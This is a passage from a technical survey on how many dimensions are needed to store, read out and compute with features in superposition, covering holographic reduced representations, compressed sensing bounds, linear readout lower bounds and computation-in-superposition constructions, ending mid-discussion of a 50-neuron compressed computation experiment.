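Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the 1990s, bind two codes by circular convolution. Entry i of the bound vector is the sum of the products of all pairs of entries, one from each code, whose positions add up to i modulo the vector length d. Unbinding recovers a value's code only approximately. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) splits the recovered vector into three parts: the value's code, noise that would be present even with a single pair, and interference from the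 other pairs.

With Plate's original codes, even a single pair produces a lot of noise. *Learning Holographic Reduced Representations with Clifford Variational Autoencoders* (2026) lists a decoding score of 0.71 for them, which is the overlap expected when the noise is as long as the signal (1/√2 ≈ 0.71). Codes made of complex numbers of length 1, for which convolution is exactly reversible, score 1.00. The same paper trained a network to produce such codes for its inputs, and items could be recovered from sums of these learned codes as well as from sums of random codes of the same type. In the test with roles and values, the learned codes did better than random codes at small widths, but the difference disappeared above 512 dimensions.

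If you know neither the role nor the value, unbinding requires searching through all the combinations. *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder* (2026), which used light scattering to generate its codes, measured how many combinations could be searched reliably for products of three codes. That number grew like d^1.56, and the fitted curve gives about 520,000 at d = 1,000, or roughly 80 possible codes for each of the three places.

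### Theory against simulation

The most detailed capacity theory is for sequences. In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) studied a network that receives one symbol at a time, shifts or otherwise scrambles its current vector, and adds the new symbol's code. They assumed that all entries of all codes are independent and have the same distribution. The scrambling must preserve the vector's length and not return it to an earlier arrangement for about d steps.

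Under these assumptions, the chance of reading a symbol correctly depends only on the number of possible symbols and on √(d/k), the ratio of the signal to the typical interference. The type of code makes no difference once k is large. The formula matched simulations of Kanerva's codes, Plate's codes and two other schemes. Setting most entries of the codes to zero also had no effect, until some codes contained only zeros.

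In a simplified version of the theory that is accurate when errors are rare, storing k symbols drawn from a set of m requires d = 4k·ln((m − 1)/(2e)) dimensions, where e is the error rate per symbol. With 27 possible symbols (the alphabet and a space) and an error rate of 1%, 10,000 dimensions hold about 350 symbols.

Accepting more errors allows the vector to hold more information in total, so a capacity figure means little without its error rate. Plate showed in 1993 that such memories store at least 0.16 bits per dimension. Frady and colleagues found a maximum of nearly 0.4 bits per dimension for an alphabet of 27 symbols and over 0.5 for large alphabets. At 0.4 bits per dimension, a 10,000-dimensional vector holds as much information as about 840 letters, but that information is spread over a longer sequence in which many letters are misread.

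Recent experiments agree with both parts of the formula. In the optical experiment, the number of pairs the system recovered with 99% accuracy grew about linearly with d. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (2026) kept the number of stored pairs at ten and enlarged the list of possible values. The dimension needed for 99% accuracy grew only with the logarithm of the list's length. However, this system stores its pairs in a larger array instead of a single vector.

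Other operations on sums need different numbers of dimensions. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) proves how many are enough for each operation, up to constant factors. In the table, δ is again the permitted chance of failure.

| Operation | Dimensions that are enough |
|---|---|
| Estimate the size of a set to within a fraction ε | log(1/δ)/ε² |
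| Count exactly how many items two sets of size k share | k² log(1/δ) |
| Test whether an item is in a set, after rounding the sum's entries to ±1 | k log(m/δ) |
| Test whether a role–value pair is in a collection, after rounding | k log(m/δ) |
| Test whether an item is in a given set in a sequence of L sets with k items in total, after rounding | kL log(Lm/δ) |

Estimating the size of a set to within 10% requires the same vector width for twenty items as for twenty thousand. Comparing two sets exactly requires a much wider vector than testing for one item, because each of the k codes in one sum interferes with each of the k codes in the other.

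The factor L in the last row may come from the method of proof. Shifted copies of the same code are not independent, so Clarkson and colleagues split the entries into groups. Frady and colleagues assume independence and do not round. Their result does not include the factor, and their simulations agree with it.

### What breaks the estimate

The derivation assumed independent codes. If the codes are correlated, their overlaps can all have the same sign, and then the interference adds up instead of partly cancelling. Suppose the codes for any two items on one topic have an overlap of 0.05, and h stores twenty of these items. An unstored item on that topic then gets a reading of 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as a stored item would get without interference. With random codes in 2,950 dimensions, its reading would be around 0.08.

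*TANSAR* (2026) gives an exact condition for limiting interference in a related memory, which stores pairs of keys and random values in a matrix. The average squared interference stays within ε² if and only if the number of pairs is at most 1 + ε²/μ², where μ is the typical overlap between keys. For random keys in d dimensions, μ² is 1/d. Keys with a typical overlap of 0.1 therefore interfere as much as random keys in 100 dimensions, however many dimensions the memory has.

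The estimate holds for any set of items chosen independently of their codes, including twenty closely related items that tend to occur together. Errors become more likely when related items also have overlapping codes, as "December" and "Christmas" did in the network trained on Wikipedia text. The interference can then cause a false alarm for an absent item that usually accompanies the stored ones.

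Unequal strengths are costly as well. If item i has strength zᵢ, the variance of the interference is the sum of the squared strengths divided by d, so one item of strength 10 interferes as much as a hundred items of strength 1. To detect the weakest item, the cut-off has to be half its strength, and the condition becomes

d ≥ 8·(z₁² + … + zₖ²)/z²·ln(m/δ)

where z is the lowest strength. Reducing just one of the twenty items to strength 0.2 raises the requirement from 2,950 dimensions to about 70,000.

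A memory that fades holds older items more weakly by design. In one version of the network that Frady and colleagues studied, every step multiplies the old vector by a number λ slightly below 1. Without this fading, the interference from an endless sequence would grow until nothing was readable. With d = 10,000 and λ = 0.996, their formula gives a signal 8.9 times the typical interference for the newest symbol, 3.3 times for one from 250 steps ago and 1.2 times for one from 500 steps ago.

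Rounding is another way to lose items. Kanerva's binary codes round each entry of a sum to a single bit by taking the majority value. For 10,000-bit codes of this kind, *Holographic Graph Neuron* (2015) calculates a capacity of 89 items. Rounding once, after adding everything, does limited damage. With ten codes, about 62% of the entries of the result agree with any given code, compared with 50% by chance. But Clarkson and colleagues show that if you round after every addition, the first code's agreement is 1/2 + 1/2^r after r codes. For ten codes this is 50.1%, barely above chance.

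Bound pairs that share parts are not fully independent either. If you multiply the product of codes a and b by the product of b and c, the two copies of b cancel, leaving the product of a and c. Clarkson and colleagues account for these dependences and still guarantee a good estimate of the size of a collection of pairs, but the vectors' width must grow with the cube of a logarithm instead of the logarithm itself.

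### Cleaning up and removing found items

Unbinding returns a noisy version of a value's code. Clean-up replaces it with the closest known code, which removes all the noise if the match is correct. Without this step, errors would build up whenever one look-up starts from the result of another. *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products* (2025) calls clean-up essential for Plate's codes because their signal is so weak compared with the noise. But comparing a vector of 2,950 entries with a million codes takes about three billion multiplications, and the paper proposes a faster method.

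Once you know that an item is in the sum, you can subtract its code, which reduces interference with the remaining items. In the example with one weak item, about 2,800 dimensions are enough to find the nineteen strong ones. After you subtract those, only the weak item remains and it is easy to detect, whereas finding it directly took 70,000 dimensions.

Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) compared ten decoding methods in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* to test how much this helps in practice. They stored random sequences in 500 dimensions, using alphabets of 5, 15 and 100 symbols, and measured how many bits per dimension each method recovered. The simplest method reads each position separately by picking the best-matching symbol. A second method corrects these readings for the known overlaps between codes, which helped with 5 symbols but hardly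 at all with 100.

Other methods first guess every symbol, then subtract all the guesses except one and read that position again. This kept decoding nearly perfect at greater lengths, but beyond a certain length accuracy collapsed, because subtracting a wrong guess leaves the real symbol in the sum and adds a false one. Subtracting one symbol at a time, starting with the one whose best match was furthest ahead of the runner-up, made accuracy decline later and more gradually.

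The best results came from combining this with a technique from compressed sensing that looks for a small set of codes that together explain the whole vector. The combination recovered 1.40, 1.34 and 1.26 bits per dimension for the three alphabets, up from previous records of 1.20, 0.85 and 0.60. For the 100-symbol alphabet, that means a 500-dimensional vector yields the information in about 95 symbols instead of 45. The combination took several orders of magnitude more computation than the simplest method.

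Codes can also be designed so that their sums are easy to separate into the original items. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) replaces random codes with codes from the theory of error correction. Its efficient algorithm is guaranteed to recover the items from a noisy sum if the noise in each block of entries is below a fixed limit, and in some cases even if a few blocks exceed it.

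Subtraction also depends on the vector being an unaltered sum of the items. When Kleyko and colleagues limited the entries to a fixed range, as many neural networks do, the methods that subtract all the guesses at once did worse than the same methods without subtraction. When the entries were limited to −1, 0 and 1, reading each position separately worked best.

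## How does the required width depend on the way items are read out?

The estimate of 2,950 dimensions for twenty items out of a million allowed the readout to fail for a small share of the possible sets of twenty. Preventing every failure with one inner product per item takes a width that grows with k², where k is the number of items in the set. A readout that solves an optimisation problem for each vector can prevent every failure with a width that grows roughly in proportion to k.

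### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is the formula for h from the first section. If the feature directions a₁, …, aₘ are the columns of a matrix A, with d rows and m columns, and z is the list of feature values, the formula becomes h = Az. The second claim, linear accessibility, is about reading the values back. The readout vectors b₁, …, bₘ are the columns of a second matrix B of the same shape, and the features are linearly accessible to within ε if

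|bᵢ·Az − zᵢ| < ε

for every feature i and every z that has at most k nonzero values, all between −1 and 1.

Activation vectors can identify every feature even when inner products cannot recover each feature's value exactly. For example, three features could have the directions a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with one feature present at a time at value 1. The three activation vectors differ, so each one identifies its feature. But a₃ equals 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, so an inner-product readout for feature 1 that returns 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ must return 0.6 for a₃, where the right answer is 0.

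A successful linear readout does not imply that a layer has the form h = Az, and is only weak evidence for it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed pairs of numbers through 256 random cosine functions and then through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 outputs, a linear readout recovered both numbers almost perfectly. But in wide networks, linear functions of the two numbers explained only about a fifth of the variance of the outputs. The rest depended on the numbers nonlinearly, and the readout did not use it.

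### Sparse optimisation

When there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many lists of values z satisfy h = Az. Compressed sensing, a field that Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg, Terence Tao and David Donoho established in 2006, picks one by assuming that few features are present. Testing every set of features is infeasible, since there are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of twenty features out of a million. Basis pursuit instead finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, |z₁| + … + |zₘ|, which a computer can do efficiently.

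Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8) in the example with three directions. Feature 3 alone can produce h with a value of 1, while features 1 and 2 together need values of 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4. Basis pursuit selects feature 3 because its sum is smaller. It also selects the correct feature when h is a₁ or a₂, because producing either from the other two directions takes values whose absolute values add up to 3 for a₁ and 2 for a₂.

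If two features could be present at once, h = (0.6, 0.8) would be ambiguous and no readout could resolve it. Two lists with at most k nonzero values each differ in at most 2k places. As Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, the lists always produce different vectors if A sends no nonzero list with at most 2k nonzero values to zero. The restricted isometry property asks for more, namely that A nearly preserves the length of every such list:

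(1 − θ)·‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + θ)·‖z‖²

If θ is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41), basis pursuit recovers every list with at most k nonzero values exactly. Small errors in h then cause only proportionally small errors in the result. The Reed–Solomon directions from earlier lack this property for k = 61, because subtracting one group of 61 from the other gives a list with 122 nonzero values that A sends to zero.

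Random directions have the property with high probability once d exceeds a constant times k·log(m/k). The probability that a random matrix badly distorts the length of any one list shrinks exponentially with d, as in the proof of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. There are roughly (em/2k)^(2k) ways to choose 2k places out of m, where e is about 2.718. The logarithm of that number grows like k·log(m/k), so a d of that order is enough to keep the chance of a bad distortion small across all the choices. For m = 1,000,000 and k = 20, k·ln(m/k) is 216, so sparse optimisation needs a few hundred dimensions, up to an unspecified constant factor.

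With perfect precision and unlimited computing time, 2k = 40 dimensions would be enough, because any 40 random directions in 40 dimensions are linearly independent. The additional dimensions allow an efficient method and tolerance to errors. Elhage and colleagues note that in various settings of compressed sensing, a width of order k·log(m/k) is also necessary. They treat this bound as an upper limit on superposition in their small networks, whose single-layer readout is weaker than sparse optimisation.

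The guarantee is harder to use for a trained network, because basis pursuit needs the matrix A, which nobody knows in advance, and checking whether a large matrix has the restricted isometry property is computationally intractable in general.

### A linear readout that works for every combination

The table compares the width that sparse optimisation needs with the two bounds that Garg and colleagues prove for linear readouts. All three results apply to every combination of at most k features.

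| Readout | Width, up to constants | What the result says |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimisation | k·log(m/k) | This width is enough to recover the values exactly |
| One fixed linear readout per feature | k²·log m | This width is enough for a fixed error ε |
| One fixed linear readout per feature | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) | At least this width is necessary for a fixed error ε, if k is at most of order log m |

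To show that k²·log m is enough, take unit directions and let each feature's readout be its own direction, so that B = A. Suppose every pair of directions has an overlap below ε/k in size. At most k features interfere with any reading, each with a value of at most 1, so the total error is below k × ε/k = ε. What remains is to pack m directions with overlaps below ε/k. Random directions achieve this when

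d ≥ 4k²·ln m/ε²

In the example, ε = 0.5 is the largest error at which a cut-off at 1/2 can separate present items from absent ones. The overlaps must then stay below 0.025, and the formula gives a required width of about 88,000 dimensions.

The proof with random directions requires this width, but other arrangements need far less. The Reed–Solomon construction with three coefficients modulo 101 gives 1,030,301 directions in 10,201 dimensions, with overlaps of at most 2/101. Twenty features together then interfere by at most 0.40, so the readout never fails. The same argument cannot work with fewer than about 1,600 dimensions because, by the Welch bound, some pair of directions must then overlap by more than 0.025.

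### Why k² growth is unavoidable for linear readouts

The Welch bound limits only one method of proof. Shi and colleagues warn that the bound does not rule out a better linear readout, since B can differ from A. Garg and colleagues prove a lower bound that applies to every choice of A and B.

The m × m matrix C = BᵀA has the entry bᵢ·aⱼ in row i and column j. This entry is the reading for feature i when only feature j is present, at value 1. The diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, and C has rank at most d.

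Suppose that some row i has 2k entries off the diagonal that are larger than ε/k in size. By the pigeonhole principle, at least k of them have the same sign. If exactly those k features are present at value 1, their interference adds up to more than ε, although feature i is absent and should read 0. A readout that always works therefore has no such row. The proof shows that if d is too small, such a row must exist:

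1. Alon's bound says that a matrix of low rank with diagonal entries near 1 must have a large entry somewhere off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply it to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features, using only the rows and columns of C for that group. If d is below a constant times (k²/log k)·log(m/k), every group contains two features that interfere by more than ε/k in at least one direction. In the example, r is about 12,300.
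2. Draw a dot for each feature and connect two dots if their features interfere by more than ε/k. Every group of r dots now contains a connected pair. Turán's theorem, a result about how many connections a graph must have to guarantee this, gives at least m²/(2r) − m/2 of them. For this choice of r, that is 2km, or 40 million in the example.
3. Each connection corresponds to at least one large entry of C. With 2km large entries in m rows, some row has at least 2k of them, which is the row that a working readout cannot have.

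The proof works on C because the directions alone don't give enough information about interference when B differs from A. It applies Alon's bound to every large group because applying it once to C would establish only one interfering pair, which may not be enough to cause an error of ε in any reading.

Alon's bound applies only when the permitted overlap is not too small for the size of the group, so the theorem requires ε above √5·k^1.5/√m. This threshold is 0.2 in the example, so ε = 0.5 qualifies. The theorem's constant is unspecified, so the theorem gives the rate at which the required width grows but no minimum width for the example.

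The bound can look more precise than it is if readers overlook these conditions. For a million features with 100 present, Barin-Pacela and colleagues give about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, and note that a typical width of 4,096 lies between the two. Both figures leave out the constants. With k = 100, the theorem also requires ε above 2.2, more than twice the largest feature value, so it doesn't establish 20,000 as a minimum.

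### Every combination or almost every combination

The next table collects the figures for twenty items out of a million, each with value 1 when present.

| Which sets of twenty must be read correctly | Readout and directions | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Every set, by limiting the overlap of each pair | Linear, random directions | 88,000 |
| Every set, by adding up the chance of failure for each set | Linear, random directions | 40,000 |
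| Every set | Linear, Reed–Solomon directions | 10,200 |
| A set chosen independently of the directions, with 99% probability | Linear, random directions | 2,950 |
| Every set | Sparse optimisation, random directions | 216 times an unspecified constant |

The figures are consistent because they apply to different questions or come from different proofs. The first four widths are sufficient, but none has been proven to be the minimum.

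The second row shows that the extra factor of k comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every set. In the typical case, the chance of misreading one item in one set is at most exp(−d/(8k)), and the bound sums this over the m items. A guarantee for every set also sums over all 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets. The logarithm of the number of sets is about 234 and that of the number of items is 13.8, which add up to about 248, so the requirement becomes 8k × 248, or about 40,000 dimensions. The logarithm of the number of sets grows like k·log(m/k), so multiplying it by 8k makes the requirement grow like k²·log(m/k).

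Some sets still fail at the smaller width. With random codes in 2,950 dimensions, a set fails if it consists of the twenty items whose codes overlap most with the code of any one absent item. Each overlap is about 0.08, so the absent item gets a reading of about 1.6, higher than the 1 expected for an item that is present. Someone who knows the codes can easily find such a set, but a set chosen without regard to the codes almost never fails this way.

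Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a typical-case guarantee for the setting of Garg and colleagues. It assumes that the directions are random and that someone fixes the set of k active features without looking at them. The feature values can be anything between −1 and 1 and can depend on each other, as long as they do not depend on the directions. All m readings are then within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

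d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

For the example with δ = 0.01, this is about 3,060 dimensions. The growth with k·log m matches the result of Thomas and colleagues for hyperdimensional computing, as Vompa acknowledges. The new theorem adds support for values of varying strength, and an extended version allows random noise in the activation vector.

Reserving half of the tolerance ε for noise means interference must stay below ε/2, which raises the width required by this guarantee fourfold, to about 12,200. This overstates the effect of noise, because interference and noise are independent and rarely both reach their limits on the same reading. In simulations without noise, with 2 to 24 active features out of at most 4,096, a formula based on the normal distribution came close to the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

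The theorem confirms that a linear readout needs a width that grows with k² only if it must work for every combination. But its probability is taken jointly over random directions and inputs, so it describes an average draw of directions and does not guarantee that any particular network's directions will work. Training also adjusts a network's directions to the combinations in its data, which violates the assumption of independence. Vompa describes the connection to real language models as speculative.

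### Overlapping directions with separate readouts

Interference on feature i depends on the products bᵢ·aⱼ between its readout bᵢ and the other features' directions aⱼ. Each direction therefore has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' readouts, but it can overlap heavily with their directions. For example, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6. The readouts b₁ = (1, −0.75) and b₂ = (0, 1.25) still recover both values exactly, because b₁·a₂ = b₂·a₁ = 0 and b₁·a₁ = b₂·a₂ = 1.

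Garg and colleagues show that this can go much further, as a slight variant of their construction makes clear. The variant starts with unit directions c₁, …, cₘ that work as their own readouts and adds two dimensions. Each feature direction aᵢ is cᵢ with the entries 3 and 0 appended, and each readout bᵢ is cᵢ with 0 and 3 appended. The appended entries add zero to every product bᵢ·aⱼ, so all the readings stay the same. But after scaling to length 1, any two feature directions overlap by about 0.9, as do any two readouts, while a feature's direction and its own readout overlap by only 0.1.

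A large overlap between two feature directions therefore does not prove that the features interfere. Avoiding interference despite the overlap requires longer vectors, however. Each readout in the construction has length √10, about 3.2, so it amplifies random noise in h by that factor. Garg and colleagues prove that if all directions and readouts have length 1 and the permitted error approaches zero, each readout must line up with its feature's direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

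A good readout may also exist without the network using it. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, argue that activations contain some noise in practice, which makes recovery sensitive to overlaps between directions. In one test of whether these overlaps predict a model's mistakes, they trained small models on SCAN, a collection of artificial commands such as "jump twice". They estimated a direction for each word and ranked the commands by how much their words' directions overlapped. Accuracy was lowest for the commands with the most overlap and rose almost steadily as the researchers included commands with less overlap.

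Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, both on questions that combine two facts and on questions that ask for facts in different languages. The results are consistent with interference causing the mistakes, but they are correlations, and concepts with similar directions may be harder to combine for other reasons.

### Adding a bias and an activation function

A network layer usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each inner product and then applies an activation function such as ReLU. Garg and colleagues prove that the worst-case bound still holds in this case for features that are either present or absent. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if its output is higher for every vector that contains feature i than for every vector that doesn't, the inner product must be higher too. A linear readout with a cut-off would then also work, so proving the bound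 for cut-offs is enough.

That proof is nearly the same as before. We can scale each readout so that its feature alone reads 1 and the empty vector reads 0. If row i of C has 2k off-diagonal entries larger than 2/k in size, at least k of them share a sign. If those k are positive, storing their features gives the absent feature i a reading above 2, higher than its reading when stored alone. If they are negative, storing feature i with k − 1 of the others pulls its reading below 0, the reading of the empty vector. In either case, no cut-off can separate the readings when feature i is present from those when it is absent.

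A bias and an activation function still help greatly with recovering the features' values. Shi and colleagues show that, for m uncorrelated features of equal variance in d dimensions, a linear readout can explain at most a fraction d/m of the variance on average. This limit is one half for two features in one dimension, but only 0.3% for a million features in 2,950 dimensions, even though a cut-off at 1/2 detects all twenty present features almost every time. Each absent feature gets a small false reading, typically 0.08, and the squared errors from a million of these far outweigh the signal from the twenty present features.

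If we subtract 1/2 from each reading, apply ReLU and double the result, nearly all the false readings become exactly 0. The readings of present features stay near 1, with a typical error of 0.16. This raises the explained variance to about 97% in the same 2,950 dimensions.

The bound for activation functions covers only readouts that apply one inner product and one order-preserving function per feature. Garg and colleagues leave two-layer readouts as an open problem. Several successive layers could carry out a form of sparse optimisation, because some methods for it are iterative. These methods start from a guess of z = 0 and compute h − Az, the part of the vector that the guess doesn't explain. They take its inner product with every feature direction, add a fraction of the results to the guess, set small values to 0 and repeat. Each round consists of linear maps and a simple function applied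 to each value, much like the layers of a network. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can implement a learned version of this procedure. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but how far trained language models read their features this way is unknown.

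## Does computing with stored items need more room than storing them?

A readout only has to return the values stored in a vector, but the next layer of a network has to compute with them. It may need to compute whether features A and B are both present, do the same for thousands of other pairs, and write all the results into another vector of d numbers. For some families of tasks, this takes far more room than storage does, because the width must grow at least like √(m log m) rather than log m.

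### From two readings to one new feature

If features A and B are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, a single neuron can compute their AND as ReLU(A + B − 1), which is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Using one neuron for every pair takes 499,500 neurons for a thousand features and about 500 billion for a million. A network computes in superposition if it produces more new features than it has neurons.

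Computing an AND tolerates less interference than detecting a single feature. Suppose a present feature gives a reading between 0.6 and 1.4, and an absent one a reading between −0.4 and 0.4. A cut-off at 1/2 then detects each feature. But the readings for A and B can add up to 1.2 when both are present and to 1.8 when only A is, so their sum can't be used to determine the AND. Separating the two cases requires every reading to be within 1/4 of its true value instead of 1/2. The widths for random directions in the last section are proportional to 1/ε², so halving the allowed error makes them four times larger. Applying a cut-off to each feature first would avoid this increase, but would take a neuron per feature.

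### Adler and Shavit's counting argument

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bound on the size of a network that computes this way. They considered a fixed architecture whose parameters alone determine which function it computes, and counted how many parameter settings it needs.

1. Choose m pairs of input features. A task is a list of the m ANDs in a particular order, so the first output might be "A and B" and the second "C and F". There are m! possible orders, and each is a different task.
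2. For each pair, take the input in which only those two features are present. Exactly one AND on the list is then true, and its position in the output shows where the task put it.
3. Running the network on all m of these inputs reveals the whole order. One setting of the parameters therefore can't solve two tasks, and the architecture needs at least m! settings.
4. With b bits, there are 2^b settings, so b must be at least log₂(m!), which is about m·log₂ m − 1.44m.

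For a million ANDs, this comes to 18.5 million bits. Some orders could be described in fewer bits, but almost all need about this many.

The width needed to hold these bits depends on the network's depth and precision. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, a network with d × d weights in each layer holds a number of bits proportional to d². Therefore d must be at least of order √(m log m), and m can be at most of order d²/log d. For example, a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights holds 268 million bits, enough to specify any ordered list of up to about 12 million ANDs. If items only need to be stored, a vector of the same width has room for over three trillion directions with overlaps of at most 0.1.

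Allowing mistakes does not change the growth rate. If the network may fail on 10% of the m test inputs, Adler and Shavit consider only orders that differ from one another on more than 20% of these inputs, so an output list with 10% errors is still closest to the correct one. At least (0.8m)! such orders exist, and telling them apart still takes 14.5 million bits for a million ANDs. The choice of test inputs matters because, if the list contains only a small share of all pairs, a network that always reports "absent" is right about most inputs with two features.

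Much of the count comes from the order of the outputs. If only the set of ANDs matters, a network without errors needs at least m·log₂(P/m) bits, where P is the number of pairs to choose from. For a million of the 50 million pairs among 10,000 features, that is 5.6 million bits. If the set has to contain every pair, only one set is possible, and the argument gives no bound.

The bound therefore applies to a whole family of functions. It does not show that any one function needs many parameters, and a specialised network may be much smaller. A trained language model computes one function, so the bound does not apply to it directly. Adler and Shavit suggest that the count could extend to differently shuffled copies of a text if training the same architecture on them always produced clearly different functions, but they do not prove that it would. They also present the bound as a limit on how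 far a model can be compressed. Shi and colleagues point out that this requires showing that the model's task meets the assumptions of the proof.

### Computing every pair with random connections

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a single fixed task, making the AND of every pair of n inputs readable. Each neuron in the layer connects to a random subset of the inputs. Each possible connection exists with probability p and has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1 followed by ReLU. A neuron's output is therefore the number of present inputs in its subset minus 1, or 0 if none is present, so it is positive only when at least two are present.

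The readout for "A and B" averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both. If A and B are present, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If A is present but B is not, a neuron adds an error only when it is also connected to another input that is present. Each of the other present inputs is connected to a given neuron with probability p, so a small p keeps the error low. But only about p²d of the d neurons are connected to both A and B, so if p is too small, there are too few to average.

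Hänni and colleagues set p to log² n/√d. This gives about log⁴ n neurons to average for each pair of inputs, however large d is, and the error shrinks as d grows. They conclude that, for a fixed number of present inputs, a width of order log⁸ n/ε² makes every AND readable to within ε.

This width grows extremely slowly with n, but the formula is useless at practical sizes. Shi and colleagues note that the eighth power of log₂ of one million is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. If the unspecified constant is 1, keeping the error below 0.22 would take more neurons than giving each of the 500 billion pairs its own neuron. The formula for p also fails at these sizes, because it gives values above 1 when d is below about 158,000.

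Choosing p directly gives much better figures. Suppose at most two of the million inputs are ever present, p is 1/4, and a cut-off at 1/2 decides each AND. The reading for A and B is exactly 1 when both are present. The likeliest failure is that A is present with a third input C, and at least half of the neurons connected to A and B are also connected to C. The chance of this is at most

(1 − p²(1 − 2√(p(1 − p))))^d ≈ 0.9916^d

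There are 5 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose the pair and the third input, so about 5,400 neurons are enough to reduce the chance of any failure to 1%. The number of neurons needed grows quickly with the number of inputs present. For twenty inputs, chosen without regard to the connections, a similar estimate gives about 175,000 neurons, while storing them takes 2,950 dimensions.

These figures assume that the layer receives each input as a separate number. If the inputs arrive in superposition, a neuron picks up interference through every input in its subset, including the absent ones. For this case, Hänni and colleagues state a theorem with a width of √n/ε², ignoring powers of log n, but their abstract gives n^(2/3).

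Errors also build up when one such layer feeds another. The paper's solution is to alternate AND layers with error-correcting layers, which makes the width grow like n^(2/3) for circuits with many layers. The guarantee holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs, and its proof is only a sketch.

### Random layers already contain the ANDs

A layer can make ANDs readable without design or training. Hänni and colleagues prove this for a layer with random, normally distributed weights and no bias. The readout for "A and B" adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign, and subtracts the outputs of the others.

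Suppose the weights have standard deviation 1. When A and B are both present, the average output is 0.80 for neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and 0.33 for the rest, a difference of 0.47. When only A is present, both groups average 0.40, so the difference is close to zero. The error in this difference shrinks like 1/√d, where d is the width, so keeping the error below ε requires a width that grows only like 1/ε², apart from powers of log n. A probe can therefore detect an AND that training did not produce and that no later layer uses.

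### Why the bounds do not conflict

The all-pairs construction appears to violate Adler and Shavit's lower bound. A million inputs have m = 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so √(m log₂ m) is 4.4 million, but in the estimate above about 5,400 neurons were enough for all the pairs.

The tasks differ, however. Computing all pairs is one task, so the parameters don't have to record a choice among many. The layer's size also doesn't include the readouts. If a later layer needs a million particular ANDs in a particular order, its weights have to encode that choice, which takes the same 18.5 million bits as before. Shi and colleagues rule out another explanation, that one result is exact and the other approximate, because applying a cut-off makes any reading with an error below 1/2 exact.

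The table gives the growth rates without constants.

| Task | Conditions | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Store m features | Fixed number present | log m |
| Make all pairs of n inputs readable | Separate inputs, fixed number present | log⁸ n/ε² |
| Make all pairs of n inputs readable | Inputs in superposition, fixed number present | √n/ε², times powers of log n |
| Run a circuit with n features per layer and many layers | At most k present, nearly all inputs | n^(2/3)·k², times powers of log n |
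| Compute any ordered list of m pairs | Fixed depth and precision | At least √(m log m) |
| Compute any ordered list of m pairs | At most two inputs present | √m·log m is enough |

The last row is Adler and Shavit's own construction, which comes close to their lower bound. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both of the AND's inputs to that set. The neurons in the set are active when both inputs arrive. Later steps average their outputs, remove the remaining noise with a cut-off and encode the results for the next layer.

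This works well as long as no input belongs to more than about m^(1/4) of the ANDs, which is about 32 when m is one million. For inputs in more ANDs, the construction uses reusable random subsets, as Hänni and colleagues do. It removes all errors at every stage, so it can run any number of stages in sequence. But allowing k inputs to be present multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2^k·log n, and k·2^k is about 21 million when k is 20.

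### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Most of the evidence on this comes from small networks, and researchers have disagreed about one of those networks.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. The inputs were mostly 0 and otherwise lay between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix first placed the inputs along nearly perpendicular directions in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons, so the neurons only had to compute the 100 ReLU terms.

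The obvious solution uses each of the 50 neurons for one input and ignores the other 50 inputs. Its average squared error per input, divided by the probability that an input is nonzero, is 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues could not establish whether this depended on sparse inputs, as computation in superposition does, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

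Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the random directions. Any two of these typically overlap by about 0.03, so each input read back from the 1,000 dimensions included small amounts of the others. The neurons could lower the error by correcting this mixture. The neurons' target was in effect ReLU(x) + Mx, where x is the list of inputs and M is a matrix of small mixing weights.

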